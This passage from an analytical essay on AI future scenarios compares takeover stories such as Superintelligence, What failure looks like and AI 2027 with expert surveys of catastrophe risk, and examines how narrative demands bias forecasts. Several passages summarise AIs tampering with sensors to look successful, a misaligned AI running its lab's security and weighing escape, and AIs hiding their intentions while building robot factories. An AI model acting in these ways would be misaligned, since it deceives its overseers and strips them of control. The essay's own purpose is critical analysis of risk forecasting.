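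Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite work on government documents, which is a useful check because officials have less reason to entertain. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) compared AI policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bloggers and novelists are therefore not the only ones who write about AI dramatically. But a strategy paper can call AI disruptive without saying specifically what will happen, and most such papers have no ending for researchers to classify.

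The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is the obvious place to look for a tally, since it covers both AGI forecasting and scenario analysis. It treats scenarios as one forecasting method beside expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and assesses how far decision-makers can rely on each. It criticizes forecasting for drawing on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, but this criticism concerns who makes the forecasts and how, rather than which futures they describe. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, under the direction of the human researchers.

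Lists of possible futures are different from counts, though the two are easy to confuse. *60+ Possible Futures* is a brainstorm whose author offered to add any distinct future with at least a 0.01% chance of happening, so a future with a 30% chance gets one line, the same as one with a 0.01% chance. Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 ways in which people and AI might coexist and notes that people surrender control in most of them. That proportion depends on how finely the author divides each kind of future. Splitting "humans stay in charge" into twenty varieties of government would reverse the result without adding any information about the world.

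### Seven ways to lose control, and what researchers believed

The closest thing to a comparison between the futures people write about and the ones they expect comes from a small part of the genre, scenarios in which AI takes control from people. By 2021, seven of these were prominent among AI safety researchers. Three variables distinguish them: whether AI's abilities jump suddenly or grow step by step, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the AI's goals come to differ from what people want.

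Two of the seven scenarios are fast. In the one most readers remember from *Superintelligence* (2014), a single AI rapidly outgrows everyone in a world much like today's. In "Flash economy", by the researcher Andrew Critch, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world's industries among themselves. Of the five slow scenarios, Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, wrote three, and Critch and Kokotajlo wrote one each.

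In three of the slow scenarios, people train AI on measurable targets, and the outcome depends on how good the targets are. If the targets capture most of what people care about, the world looks fine for a long time while people lose control, and some people may survive. If AI systems only have to make things look good, they eventually find it easier to tamper with the sensors than to improve the world. If the target is production, AI systems use up the water and the air. The cruder the target, the sooner it becomes too late to stop, and the more small accidents happen first as warnings.

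Researchers also compared the seven stories on other features, nine in all, including competitive pressure and whether the AI systems cooperate. They did not compare which countries are involved. Competition matters a great deal in several of the stories, but it can be between any firms or states.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke and colleagues, 2021) reports how likely specialists found such stories. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved, and to divide the probability among five well-known scenarios and "other".

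| Scenario | Median probability, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly dominates the world (*Superintelligence*) | 10–12.5% |
| Many AIs seek influence, then fail catastrophically | 10–12.5% |
| AIs pursue easily measured goals and people lose influence | 10–12.5% |
| A war that AI made possible or worse | 10–12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse | 10–12.5% |
| Other | 20% |

The medians don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer to a separate question. They are very close to one another, but respondents disagreed a lot. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

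Clarke and colleagues observe that the *Superintelligence* scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents found it no more likely. "Other" had the highest median, and most of the scenarios that respondents described under that heading had no public write-up. This is evidence that informed people took some futures seriously that nobody had written up. It isn't conclusive. "Other" is a catch-all, so each future in it may be improbable, and the remark about scrutiny is the researchers' judgement rather than a count.

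They also report that most discussion in their community concerned AI systems taking control, while the median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios a combined 50% of the probability. When *p* is 0.5, the selection ratio is the share of writing about takeover divided by the remaining share. If takeover made up 80% of what people wrote about AI catastrophe, the ratio would be 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If it made up 60%, the ratio would be 1.5. Nobody measured that share, so the actual ratio can't be calculated.

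Another result suggests that the best-known story becomes less convincing with study: 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since they entered the field. Some may have done so only because they came to think that something else would happen first. These results also date from a time when even the best chatbots could do little. A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), measures how convincing AI experts find different accounts of the threat. This helps explain their disagreement, but it doesn't replace the missing probabilities, because an expert can find a story convincing and still think it unlikely.

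### Eleven storylines, coded

A small example shows what a count of nonfiction scenarios would involve. It takes the seven takeover scenarios and adds Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and the two endings of *AI 2027*, under these rules:

- **Ending.** It is extreme if humanity dies out, permanently loses control of its future or spreads into space.
- **Takeoff.** It is fast if it takes about a year or less, and slow if AI improves step by step without a sudden jump.
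- **Countries.** A country counts if the text names it and its government or companies drive events.
- **Decisive moment.** There is one if a reader can point to the event or choice that settles the outcome.

| Storyline | Ending | Takeoff | Countries | Decisive moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, best-known scenario (2014) | Extreme: one AI rules | Fast | None | Yes: the jump in intelligence |
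| *What failure looks like*, part 1 (2019) | Extreme: people lose most control | Slow | None | No |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 (2019) | Extreme: AIs take control | Slow | None | Yes: a chain of failures in a crisis |
| "Soft takeoff" (2019) | Extreme: one AI rules | Slow | None | Unclear |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) | Extreme: death or total loss of control | Slow | None | No |
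| "Production Web" (2021) | Extreme: extinction | Slow | None | No |
| "Flash economy" (2021) | Extreme: extinction | Fast | None | Unclear |
| *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | None: stops in 2026 | None | US, China | No |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Left open | Fast | US, China | No |
| *AI 2027*, race | Extreme: near-total extinction | Fast | US, China | Yes: committee vote |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Extreme: expansion into space | Fast | US, China | Yes: committee vote |

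These storylines are an illustration, not a random sample, and only one person coded them, so agreement between coders can't be measured. A second coder would be most likely to disagree about the two "unclear" entries. In "Soft takeoff", one AI buys more hardware, improves itself and pulls further ahead until nobody can resist it, and it's hard to name the day when that happens. "Flash economy" begins with a breakthrough, but people lose their last chance only in the second year, after they have come to depend on the machines.

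Nine of the eleven endings (82%) are extreme. But seven of those nine were included because they describe takeovers, so their endings were certain to be extreme. The figure also depends on how "extreme" is defined. If it covers only extinction or something very near it, and the text has to be definite about it, the number falls to three (27%). Part 1 of *What failure looks like* is the easiest to reclassify. People lose most of their control in it, but they may survive, and the world could resemble one in which today's large companies and states carried on with machines in charge.

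Five of the storylines in the table are fast and five are slow, so people do write about slow catastrophes. "Production Web" reaches extinction without a sudden jump or a decisive moment, so an extreme ending doesn't require the rest of the pattern. Only the two halves of *AI 2027* combine all four features. The contest between the United States and China appears in three works, and Kokotajlo wrote one of them and led another. If the combination now seems typical of AI scenarios, that may be because a single text that has it became famous. The table isn't enough to test this explanation, but it is a reason to look at what circulates as well as what people write.

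Even if these eleven texts were a random sample, a count of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from just under half to nearly all. Estimating a share to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred independent scenarios, and more here because the writers borrow from one another.

A count of AI scenarios would also need a rule about what to count as one case. The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios together. The Foresight Institute published two, meant to widen the range of futures that people discuss. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, builds its scenarios by combining six uncertainties in different ways. If every scenario counts separately, a few institutions that aim for variety can make the whole genre look varied. If every publication counts once, somebody has to choose one ending to represent a report that has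 five.

The apocalyptic share of AI scenarios also depends on whether the count is of titles or readings. If nine quiet scenarios have 1,000 readers each and one apocalyptic scenario has a million, the apocalyptic one accounts for 10% of titles and 99% of readings. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them measures how strongly readers and the media prefer the apocalypse once both kinds of story exist.

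## How the needs of a story change the content of a forecast

Forecasters can leave most questions about 2030 open. They can give a 30% chance of a war and a range of dates for a new technology without predicting who will be president. Someone writing a story set in 2030 has to decide whether the war happens, when the technology arrives and who is president, and also has to keep readers interested until the end. These requirements change what a scenario predicts, even if the writer cares only about accuracy.

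### Good-story bias

Fiction can also distort its audience's judgement through what Bostrom called good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002). He pointed out that people get many of their ideas about the future from films, television and novels. If their sense of what is realistic comes from fiction, they will overrate the futures that make good stories, because those futures feel familiar.

Bostrom compared two futures. In one, humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. In the other, human heroes drive off an invasion of monsters or robot warriors. He thought the first might be much more probable, but hardly anyone makes films about it because it wouldn't be much fun to watch, so people may dismiss it as far-fetched. He suggested that anyone who believes in this bias should raise their probability for boring futures and lower it for dramatic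 ones.

Sudden extinction is a boring scenario in Bostrom's sense, and he thought that correcting for the bias toward good stories might raise the total probability of an existential catastrophe. Someone who calls extinction by AI unlikely because it sounds like a film has used only half of Bostrom's argument. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, no hero saves humanity. The slowdown ending is closer to Bostrom's monster film, since human researchers expose the dangerous AI and their side wins. By his reasoning, readers should be more suspicious of the slowdown ending.

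Bostrom introduced the bias as a supposition and did not test it. He called the psychology of risk perception a messy field with ambiguous data on bias. His argument is also about what audiences believe, while the effects below come from the work of writing and would occur even if no reader were biased.

### One timeline, without the shocks

An author who tells a single story usually has to leave out unlikely events. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) shows how this can change a forecast. Posted three days after *AI 2027*, it keeps most of that scenario's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war grows into what people call a "Second Great Depression". China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest maker of advanced chips, wreck their own factory to keep China from taking it. Replacements will take more than four years to build. As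 Americans turn against AI, the president limits how many chips the AI company OpenBrain may use. By the end of 2027 progress is very slow, and superhuman AI does not arrive this decade.

Yitz did not think this was the most likely course of events. He wanted to show that the one in *AI 2027* was not inevitable.

The *AI 2027* team agreed that it could happen. Suppose, they said, that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each have a 30% chance. Each will probably not happen, so none of them gets into the story, but it is more likely than not that at least one of them will. If the three are independent, the probabilities are:

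| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| No shock | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% |
| Exactly one shock | 14.7% for each, 44.1% in total |
| Exactly two shocks | 6.3% for each pair, 18.9% in total |
| All three | 2.7% |

The future without shocks is the best single guess, more than twice as likely as a future with only a crash or one with only a war. Yet the chance of at least one shock is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so an author who picks any single path, even the most likely one, will probably be wrong about the shocks. Yitz's story, which has all three shocks, is much less likely than the story it responds to.

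Leaving out shocks also affects the date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that advanced AI arrives in 2027 if nothing goes wrong. A crash would delay it by one year, unrest by two and a war by four, and the delays add up. The most likely year is still 2027, with a 34% chance, but the median is 2029. A story set in 2027 is two years ahead of the median, although its author has made no mistake. The team gave shocks like these as part of the reason their median dates were later than their most likely year.

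Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that it be read as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of the possibilities are slower. This is consistent with the claim that 2027 was the most likely year, because when a forecast is spread over several decades, even the most likely year has a fairly small chance.

The 66% depends on the three shocks being independent, which they probably aren't, since a war over Taiwan would probably crash the markets. If they always occurred together, the chance of at least one would be only 30%, and a future without shocks would be more likely than not. But the team ended their list with "etc.", which suggests there are more than three possible shocks. With five independent shocks at 30% each, the chance of at least one rises to 83%, and an author would still leave out all five.

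Some shocks would hardly matter. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI data centre by 15–17% or more. The *AI 2027* team replied that the computing power behind the largest AI grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 17% increase in cost would offset about six weeks of growth. A war that destroyed the main chip factories would be far more serious, and it is a realistic possibility. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites China's military build-up, its specialised invasion barges and its landing exercises with civilian ferries.

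Picking the most likely path makes a story too fast only if the events left out would mostly cause delays. Authors also leave out unlikely good luck, such as a discovery that makes training a hundred times cheaper. For AI in the late 2020s, delays probably outweigh lucky breaks, because the fast path depends on investment, chip supply and research all continuing to go well.

Yitz's story is slower than *AI 2027* but hardly less dramatic. It includes a depression, an invasion and an act of heroic sabotage, because he needed events large enough to explain the delay. Forty small delays, such as late power lines, cautious customers and disappointing training runs, could have moved the date just as far, but they would be very hard to turn into a plot.

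### The price of detail

Every event an author adds makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With twenty such steps, it is 12%. A reader who checks the story one step at a time may find nothing to object to, even though the whole story probably won't happen. Added detail can make a story more convincing even as it makes the story less probable, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments.

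Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a story is often a bad argument against its ending, because other stories can end the same way. Suppose a detailed story about an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of coming true. If 29 other catastrophe stories are equally likely and no two can both come true, together they give a 30% chance of catastrophe. People who ignore the other ways to reach an outcome can get the estimate they want. They can make catastrophe look unlikely by listing ten hurdles an AI would have to clear, or likely by listing ten things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive.

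An author who works forwards from the present may also miss the most likely path. Suppose the next event is A with a 60% chance or B with a 40% chance. Three equally likely things could follow A, so each complete path through A has a 20% chance. One particular thing follows B 90% of the time, so that path has a 36% chance. An author who always picks the most likely next event will choose A and end up on a less likely path. *AI 2027* was rewritten after a complete draft was scrapped, which may have made such cases easier to notice.

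Prose also hides how sure an author is of each step. The group behind *AI 2027* has noted that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" and then carry on with the plot. *AI 2027* puts some of the doubts in footnotes and expandable boxes. Readers who skip these will find the events of 2029 described as confidently as those of 2025.

### Few actors, rising tension and a turning point

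Readers can follow only so many characters. Two actors have one relationship between them, while ten have 45, and a writer who tried to follow all 45 would soon lose track of the story. *AI 2027* has one leading American company, and its rivals in the scenario are three to nine months behind.

Max Harms, who liked most of the scenario, objected that a crowd of racing competitors was more realistic than a single leader. The authors replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that in a very fast takeoff even a short lead becomes a large gap in ability. This gives the single leader a factual basis beyond its convenience for the plot, but the argument depends on the fast takeoff. If progress is slower, firms that start a few months behind have nearly the same AI as the leader, so a committee at one company can't settle the future alone.

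A plot also needs rising tension. *AI 2027* includes setbacks, but OpenBrain's research multiplier climbs from 1.5 to 50 without falling back. Some real trends, such as growth in computing power, have been that steady, but public reactions and business plans are usually less orderly. In Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 looks like*, which he wrote before he had a team or a large audience, hype about AI rises and then fades.

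*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* compares the 2011 film *Contagion* with the COVID-19 pandemic. The film-makers hired a scientist who had helped eradicate smallpox, but their virus still kills 25–30% of the people it infects in every age group, many within 48 hours, and society nearly collapses. The real virus killed between 0.005% and 1% of infected people under 70, usually at least two weeks after exposure, and took about four months to cause lockdowns around the world. The essay speculates that a film with the real plot would have earned much less than the $136.5 million that *Contagion* took.

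One film and one pandemic can't establish a general rule. The film-makers were not trying to predict the next outbreak, and the Black Death was deadlier than their virus. The essay also suggests that readers be a little more sceptical of a prediction if it would make a successful book or film, would mean living in interesting times, and is due in the next three or four decades. "A little" is about right, because a 1961 prediction that people would walk on the Moon within ten years would have met all three conditions and come true.

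A story with a turning point must also give the people in it a real choice. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily work by the time researchers find signs that it is misaligned. A reader, Wei Dai, asked why it would not act at that point. It could presumably tell that people had caught it, yet in the slowdown ending it lets them lock the memory that its copies share.

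The *AI 2027* team's round-up of criticism records that Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had thought of it himself but left the story unchanged because there were several ways the plot could make sense. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics. The committee might lock the memory before Agent-4 learned of the decision. An escape attempt might be too risky. He also accepted that readers could take the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending. All these explanations are possible, but people get their choice only if at least one is true, so the hopeful branch is less likely than its plot alone suggests.

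### Why the ending is the hardest part

Forecasters can stop where their evidence runs out, but an author who has spent fifty pages building up to superintelligence has to show what it does when it arrives, which nobody knows how to predict.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. According to his account, reprinted in LessWrong's *Vinge's Law*, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile. In a later essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he recalled that writers who tried to work out the effects of technology in detail increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the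 first people to warn about superintelligent AI, later turned Vinge's lesson into the rule that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors.

Scenarios may have extreme endings partly because those endings are easier to write. If AI kills everyone, the author doesn't have to describe the next fifty years, and if it faithfully serves people, the author can write about the people. It is much harder to describe decades in which superhuman minds live beside humans and pursue their own projects, some helpful and some not, because the author has to invent the projects. Nobody has tested this explanation, and authors may simply think extreme endings are more likely.

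*AI 2027* acknowledges the problem. Where the story branches, it compares writing the scenario to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It continues anyway, on the grounds that much of the project's value would be lost if it merely asserted that the AI would find some way to win. As a result, the scenario stays detailed while its authors become less and less sure of it.

Some critics think extinction scenarios lack detail where it matters most. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that they spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science of misaligned AI and then deal with the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, takes *AI 2027* as his main example. He has always assumed that machines could surpass people in ability, but he wants to know how and why they would kill nearly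 everyone. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a simultaneous attack on every continent without being noticed. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, had made a similar case in 2025 in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, arguing that causing human extinction would not be easy, even for an AI.

The usual reply is that a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win. Kaveh thinks this analogy fails because the physical world has friction, distance and shortages that a chessboard lacks. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't move materials. But his point about secrecy is weaker against *AI 2027* than against stories in which an AI plots in hiding. By the end of 2028 in the race ending, factories are making a million robots a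 month with the approval of both governments, whose officials believe the machines are on their side, so the AI has to hide its intentions but not its factories. His objection to the speed still holds, since the build-up takes about two years, and a reader who doubts that schedule has good reason to doubt the date of 2030.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) collects examples of how AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman present these as possibilities that people can work to avoid, and hope that describing them will build public support for prevention. Each detail added to a single long story makes that story less likely to come true. Describing several routes to the same ending reduces this problem, because the ending no longer depends on one chain of events.

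### What writing out the steps reveals

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, believes, however, that stories can help people think clearly about AI. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals for advanced AI fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and checks whether each actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

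For example, the post quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks what America would do after beating China to AGI. If America were a year ahead and China responded with a crash programme of its own, America could spend that year hacking Chinese laboratories, bombing them, selling its AI to China, or doing nothing and enjoying the economic growth. People can support winning the race without choosing among these options, but an author has to choose in order to write the next chapter.

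Retraining schemes for workers who lose their jobs to AI raise a similar problem. In earlier waves of automation, people moved into work that machines could not do. If AI can do all office work, displaced workers might move into manual jobs, but the author has to decide whether there are enough of those jobs and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do them too. The comparison with earlier technologies looks much weaker once the author considers these questions.

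The group also found a mistake in its own plans this way. For its next scenario, it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform every human programmer. But it realised that neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping its promise, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group added an emergency programme to the scenario to develop that technology, and also changed its actual policy priorities. An essay in favour of a treaty could have mentioned verification in one line without anyone noticing that the tools would have to come years earlier.

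In the finished scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two countries make their deal in 2029 and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course rather than predicting that governments will take it, but it does try to predict what would happen if they did. The project suspects that few other people test policies this way because doing so may expose problems in the policies they like, while testing a rival's proposal takes a lot of work and wins few arguments.

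The criticisms of *AI 2027* are some of the best evidence for this view. Kaveh could challenge the logistics because *AI 2027* gives a date and describes the factories. Wei Dai could ask about the shared memory because it includes a scene in which people lock it. Yitz could keep the technology and change the politics. None of them could have done this with only the claim that misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous.

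Scenario scrutiny is much better at finding contradictions than at estimating probabilities. If several capable people try and fail to write a plausible story in which a policy works, that is a serious warning, but a single success shows only that the policy could work. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and compares a scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. A client should insist on seeing a blueprint, but having one isn't reason enough to hire the firm. The group also warns that writing a scenario can make people more confident while they are still confused about the parts they covered only superficially, and that they may overestimate how likely a future is because they have imagined it in detail.

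The result of the test also depends on which story the author uses. The group argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in *AI 2027*, where the decisive choices come long before any court could act. It accepts that people worried mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which courts have time to make companies pay and liability might help. Similarly, a plan for rationing scarce chips looks pointless in *AI 2027* and essential in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*. The group says this dependence is partly why it writes many scenarios, with different starting conditions and branch points.

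## Who writes AI scenarios, and how their views of risk shape the endings

An author's choice of starting conditions and branch points depends partly on how dangerous they already think AI is. Many of the best-known scenarios come from people who study AI risk for a living, and they tend to think a catastrophe is several times more likely than other AI researchers do. The most prominent hopeful texts come from the heads of AI companies, who also expect AI to transform the world soon but expect it to go well.

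### Safety researchers and forecasters

Four researchers and a blogger wrote *AI 2027*. The researchers were Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project. Larsen did safety research at MIRI and founded the Center for AI Policy. Dean was a Harvard computer science student who had held an AI policy fellowship. Their short biographies list no training in economics, diplomacy or Chinese politics.

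In 2024 Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander had put his own figure at about 33% the year before, and thought humanity would probably survive, at least for a while. The race ending follows from Kokotajlo's view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome.

An author who always writes the ending they think most likely will write a catastrophe whether they put its probability at 55% or 95%. Ten such authors who each gave catastrophe a 60% chance would publish ten scenarios that end in catastrophe, even though each thinks humanity has a 40% chance of avoiding it.

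Kokotajlo's figure is high even among his colleagues. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median was 25%, and only nine said 70% or more. If each of those nine were ten times as likely to write a scenario as each of the other 50, the nine would write about 64% of the group's scenarios.

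*AI 2027* has two endings, neither of which the AI Futures Project regards as good. The group later summarised them as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. It set out the future it wants in *AI 2040*.

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, is at least as worried. He speaks only for himself in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, and his best guess is also that everyone will be effectively dead within about six years. He calls the race ending of *AI 2027* the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". But he also sees a decent chance that superintelligence is decades away. He thinks humanity will probably be safe if it reaches 2050 without handing the planet to AI or causing some other huge disaster, and he wants people to plan for that future too. His month-by-month alternative to *AI 2027* still describes a fast takeoff, because he was also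 writing about the path he thought most likely.

Paul Christiano wrote his stories of lost control to explain a danger, not to describe the future he thought most likely. In a 2023 post he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that would kill most people. He therefore thought a takeover would leave most people alive about half the time, which fits his story *What failure looks like*, in which people lose control but may survive. A reader who took the story as a forecast would overestimate how pessimistic he was.

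### Company leaders and investors

By the time *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. They share the scenario's fast timeline, but the futures they write about end very differently.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. It describes a future in which powerful AI achieves 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, cures most diseases, and may double the human lifespan to about 150. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year.

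In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly". He therefore considers a good ending the most likely, whereas Kokotajlo considers a bad one most likely. But Amodei's essay is extreme compared with what experts expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 on what would follow if AI matched or surpassed the best humans by 2030. The median expert expected American life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 95 by 2100, and developing economies to grow by about 6% a year in 2050. Experts gave only a one-in-ten chance that this growth would reach 11%. They also expected life satisfaction to barely change.

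Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is more relaxed in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He writes that the takeoff has started, but people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He says researchers must solve alignment, and that superintelligence should then be made cheap and widely available. The essay gives no probability of catastrophe and doesn't mention extinction. Two years earlier, Altman had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the omission probably doesn't mean he thought extinction was impossible.

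Both men run companies that need customers and enormous investment, and a story in which AI cures cancer helps to attract both. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits. In January 2026 he published a long companion essay on the dangers. Frightening stories can serve a company too, because they imply that its product is very powerful. Executives' commercial interests are therefore a reason to check what they write, but don't show whether they have exaggerated the benefits or the dangers. Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts of AI progress were only slightly too high, but nobody can yet check whether the endings of their scenarios are accurate.

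Investors have a similar interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, runs a fund that profits if spending on AI grows as he predicts. Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns stakes in many AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error. Both his optimistic ending and his decision to invest follow from that view.

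### Think tanks, novelists and sceptics

Think tanks write for officials with many different responsibilities, so they tend to publish several futures at once. One think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, attached no probabilities to its scenarios, so nobody can check whether the endings match what its staff believe.

Novelists seldom give probabilities either, and their stories often have no ending for humanity as a whole. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Kokotajlo recalled an early workshop on writing about the future of AI. He and some others wrote timelines, but many participants wrote about a character instead, such as a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband. A story like that can be set in a world that is neither doomed nor saved. Some people write both kinds. Harms, for example, was working on a novel about China nationalising its AI industry when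 he reviewed *AI 2027*.

Sceptics have mostly replied with essays. Sun mentions Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, who argued that *AI 2027* hides how much power people have to change course and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. The computer scientist Ben Recht objected that forecasts mix evidence with advocacy. The pseudonymous blogger titotal found errors in the model behind *AI 2027*'s dates. These critics could all make their objections without saying what will happen instead.

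The *AI 2027* team invited people to write alternative scenarios and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. According to Kokotajlo, they received about 15 entries, most of them poor. He suggested that fear of being criticised later for their predictions keeps people from writing scenarios. This may be true of some sceptics, but others think nobody can predict events in such detail, so it would be odd for them to try.

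The amount of work involved is another obstacle. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in about two months at half-time, but he estimated that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work. Few people can put that much work into a free website unless someone pays them. The AI Futures Project relies on donations and grants, and people who think AI is a grave danger have more reason to fund such work than people who think it is a normal technology.

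### What wider groups expect

Surveys show how unusual these authors are, but each survey asks about a slightly different disaster.

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from autumn 2023 and was published in 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording probably affected the answers. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

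People who find such a survey's questions silly may skip them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method says that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. In 2023 the organisers also looked up demographic details for many researchers who had not taken part. Those details can help show whether the sample has too few professors, for example, but not whether it has too few people who are relaxed about AI.

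In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 specialists in AI and other risks and 80 superforecasters exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts. For distant events, whose outcomes would come too late to decide the prizes, the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert's final forecast was a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander noted that the organisers had hoped the two groups would converge.

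The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller project that brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. One side consisted of worried specialists and the other mainly of superforecasters. Their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160.

The newest figures, from May and June 2026, come from LEAP. Its experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists, according to its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

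| Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | 25% |
| Worried side of the 22-person project | Existential catastrophe from AI | 20% |
| Sceptical side of the same project | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity dies because of AI | 12% |
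| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity dies because of AI | 2.1% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than a tenth of humanity dies because of AI | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than a tenth of humanity dies because of AI | 2% |

The tournament's AI experts thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction. Almost everybody dies in the race ending of *AI 2027*, so the extinction estimate is the better one to compare it with. One scenario in 20 would end in extinction or something similar if the proportion matched the 2023 researchers' median, and 14 in 20 would if it matched Kokotajlo's 70%.

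Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the survey asks for them. The tournament's organisers asked members of the public about existential risk, and the median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used different examples and asked for odds instead of percentages. People who say 0.1% may mean little more than "very unlikely".

The Forecasting Research Institute found that in spring 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts and 69.8% of its superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Someone can hold that view and still give catastrophe a 5% chance, but they can't express both beliefs in a story with one ending.

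### Do the authors know more?

Scenarios aren't wrong just because their authors are unusual. An engineer may go into bridge inspection because she worries about bridges, but her worry doesn't show whether the crack she has found is real. Anyone who can examine the crack should ignore her motives. This point was also central to the dispute over Nuño Sempere's doubts about selected arguments.

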